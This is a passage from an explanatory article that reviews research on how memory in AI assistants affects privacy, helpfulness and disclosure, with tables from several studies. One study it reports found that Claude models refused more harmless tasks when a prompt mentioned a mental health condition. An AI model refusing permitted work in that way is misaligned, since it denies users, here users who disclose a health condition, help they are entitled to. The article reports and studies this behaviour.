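| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
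| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

Subtracting the unsuitable rate from the suitable one gives a score like J, the measure used earlier for refusals. The instruction raised this score from 0.02 to 0.72 for Gemini and from 0.35 to 0.71 for Claude. It made the models more selective, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly made models refuse more or less of everything. The instruction may have worked because the models could easily tell which preferences were out of place once told to check. Yoon and colleagues deliberately left out cases on which reasonable people might disagree, and the instruction would probably help less with those.

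Stored facts can also become outdated. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists ways that stale memories could harm a user's health. An assistant might recommend a medicine because it worked before, without checking what else the user now takes, or repeat advice that stopped being safe when the user became pregnant. An assistant with no record of a user's medicines has a reason to ask about them, but one with an old record may not ask.

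Remembering a health condition can also lead to more refusals. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested AI agents on 176 harmless tasks, each the benign counterpart of a harmful one. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel. Others began with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

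| Model | Refused with no biography | Refused with the biography | Refused with the condition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 28% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 13% | 16% |

Opus refused about 14 more of the 176 tasks when the extra sentence was included. The ordinary biography had already added about 18 refusals, so a rule against storing health facts would prevent less than half of the increase. Yildirim cautions that the effects of the sentence were modest and not always statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. The biography was also part of the prompt, not retrieved from a memory system. Still, a user might reasonably keep a diagnosis out of memory to avoid extra refusals, even if she fully trusted the company with her data.

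### A simulation of 80 conversations

These tests measure what an assistant does with a given set of memories. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (October 2026) examined how memory changes what users go on to reveal. They built 300 simulated users from US census survey records, each with 24 attributes such as age, job, income, race, disability and citizenship. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant about everyday matters. Four other models took turns as the assistant.

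In both conditions, the assistant's model wrote a summary after each conversation and added it to a record. The assistant could read the record during later conversations only in the memory condition. Any difference between the records therefore came from how memory changed the conversations.

To measure the privacy risk, the team had the assistant's model guess all 24 attributes from the record:

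leakage = the sum of the weights of the attributes guessed correctly, averaged over users

The weights add up to 1. Overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, get less weight so they don't dominate the result. Several attributes have only two possible values, so some correct guesses are luck. The differences between conditions therefore matter more than the result in any one condition.

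| Assistant model | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

Memory increased leakage by 5 to 8 percentage points by the end of the conversations, and the gap generally grew as they went on. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage, because users who didn't have to repeat themselves wrote less. Stronger models could extract more from the same records. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed 66% correctly with memory and 59% without.

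Memory also made the answers much better. For the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, the average helpfulness rating rose from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5. Coherence, which measures whether the assistant is consistent with earlier conversations and builds on them, rose from 3.2 to 4.5.

### How remembering leads to more disclosure

The extra leakage came from a feedback loop. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, and this goes into the summary. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes the user does shift work, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which also goes into the summary. With memory, 38% of the assistant's replies included a fact or assumption about the user that came only from an earlier conversation.

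In the first conversation, when the assistant had nothing to remember, users revealed an attribute outright in about 14% of their messages in both conditions. In the later conversations the team analysed, the rate after the assistant's first reply was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the assistant's remarks caused this by editing its replies in ten conversations. They removed every mention of a randomly chosen group of attributes and left mentions of another group in place. The model newly guessed 58 per 1,000 attributes in the edited group and 96 per 1,000 in the other. The edits reduced disclosure about twice as much as their effect on the next message would predict, which suggests that each mention also makes later mentions more likely.

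Correcting a model's wrong assumption usually reveals the right answer, and declining to discuss a subject can be revealing too. In a version of the simulation where users avoided stating their attributes, uninsured users declined to discuss health insurance 21% of the time and insured users 7%. After a user declined, the model guessed their insurance status correctly more often if they were uninsured (41%, up from 27%) but less often if they were insured (71%, down from 90%). It had apparently treated reluctance as a sign that the person had no insurance. This is a correlation, since the simulated users chose when to decline, and real people may be reluctant to discuss different things.

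A pilot with eight real people found a similar effect. Each participant had 30 conversations about matters in their own lives, with the assistant's memory switching on and off every five conversations. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes directly. For every participant, the model made more of its first correct guesses while memory was on. For seven of the eight, it correctly guessed at least one attribute they didn't remember revealing. This is decent evidence that the effect exists outside the simulation, but eight people are too few to estimate its size.

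### Filtering memory or limiting its use

Kaneko and colleagues then compared ways to reduce leakage in the two open-weight models.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, attributes removed from users' messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, attributes removed before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
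| Memory, assistant told not to state or assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Removing attributes before storage, the method closest to a storage limit, kept most of the gain in helpfulness but lost about three-quarters of the gain in coherence. The instruction limited use instead. Under it, the assistant was not to state, assume or ask to confirm the user's attributes unless the user raised them, but it could still draw on what the user had asked for, tried or preferred. This kept all of the gain in helpfulness and about three-quarters of the gain in coherence.

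Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the assistant's reply is the best place to intervene. That seems right for the attributes they studied, but there are three reasons to be careful about applying their conclusion to a rule like Claude's.

The filter removed all 24 attributes, including jobs, homes and household size, which Claude saves by default. A rule that excludes only sensitive topics would remove much less, so it should reduce quality less but also prevent less leakage. The coherence rating is also higher when an assistant carries earlier information forward, so any form of forgetting lowers it almost by definition. Some users would accept a lower score in return for not having their race or disability on file.

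The more serious problem is that none of the 24 attributes is a medicine or an allergy. A use limit does users little harm if the assistant can always answer well without mentioning their citizenship. But the woman who takes warfarin needs the assistant to bring up a health fact she hasn't mentioned in that conversation, and the instruction forbids this for the attributes it covers. A version for health would need an exception for safety, and the model would have to judge when the exception applies.

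The storage filter reduced leakage slightly more than the instruction did, which helps if someone steals the record. But even after filtering, the model guessed half of the attributes correctly. A person's ordinary requests and habits still reveal a lot when the obvious facts are left out of memory.

### Storing exact details separately

A system can also keep a sensitive detail but lock it away until the user agrees to its use. In August 2026, Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, introduced a memory system called SP-Mem that does this in three steps:

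1. When the user reveals something private, the system writes a disguised version to the main memory. An email address becomes a placeholder, for example, and a number becomes a range.
2. It puts the exact value in a separate protected store, with a key that links the two.
3. When a later request needs the exact value, the assistant asks for permission. If the user refuses, it works from the disguised version.

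The team tested SP-Mem on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users. Some requests needed only ordinary preferences, such as a taste in food. An assistant with access to the user's whole history exposed an exact private detail in 16% of its replies to these requests, compared with 0.33% for SP-Mem. When users had refused permission, SP-Mem still exposed a detail about 1% of the time.

SP-Mem's effect on usefulness depended on the model and on what it was compared with. When the assistant was allowed to use private details, an AI judge compared SP-Mem's answers with answers based on the full history. With GPT-5.2, the judge rated SP-Mem's answers at least as good at completing the task in 65% of comparisons. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, the figure was 45%, so the full history won more than half the time. SP-Mem won or tied in at least 77% of comparisons with three existing memory systems.

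SP-Mem never requested permission unnecessarily, but it failed to request it in 8% to 16% of the cases that required it, depending on the model. If an address is missing from a form, the user will notice and supply it, but the user in the warfarin case might not realise that anything was missing. The exposure test checked only for exact values, so it wouldn't count a reply that revealed a disguised but still embarrassing version.

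Storing a general version of a fact suits account numbers and addresses, because the assistant rarely needs the exact value, and both the user and the assistant know when it does. It is less suited to health information. "Takes a heart medicine" is less private than "takes warfarin", but it may be too vague for the assistant to give the right warning.

### How people react when an assistant holds back sensitive facts

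People in one experiment trusted an assistant more when it couldn't see the facts they considered sensitive. For *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the biology trial) recruited 450 people in the United States. An AI agent spoke for each participant in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Before the chat, participants gave real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

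Some agents had all the information, some had everything except the sensitive facts, and some had none. The table shows the estimated change in participants' ratings compared with an agent that had all the information.

| What the agent could see | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except sensitive facts | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Nothing | −2.07 | +0.97 | +0.97 |

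Withholding only the sensitive facts produced about nine-tenths of the gain in trust from withholding everything. This supports having a rule for sensitive topics, at least when users choose the topics themselves. But Anthropic and other companies write their own lists, which may not match what a particular user wants to keep private.

Some agents sent messages on their own but stopped for approval when they detected something sensitive. People who used these agents were less concerned about privacy and more trusting than people who had to approve every message, and how much the agent could see mattered less to them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger feeling of control. These results are a reason for agents to ask only when something sensitive comes up.

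The participants were worried about an agent telling other people their secrets, though, which is a different risk from an assistant remembering a diagnosis in a private chat. The study also took about 15 minutes. Nobody had to explain the same allergy repeatedly or got bad advice because the agent lacked a fact, so participants experienced the benefits of withholding information and few of the drawbacks.

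None of these studies is a trial of a storage limit in an assistant that people use. The studies of real ChatGPT memories counted what ChatGPT saved but did not measure whether users were better off. A company could run such a trial by turning on a setting like Claude's for a random group of consenting users. It could then compare how often users with and without the setting repeated a health fact, deleted a memory, or got an answer that ignored something they had already told the assistant.
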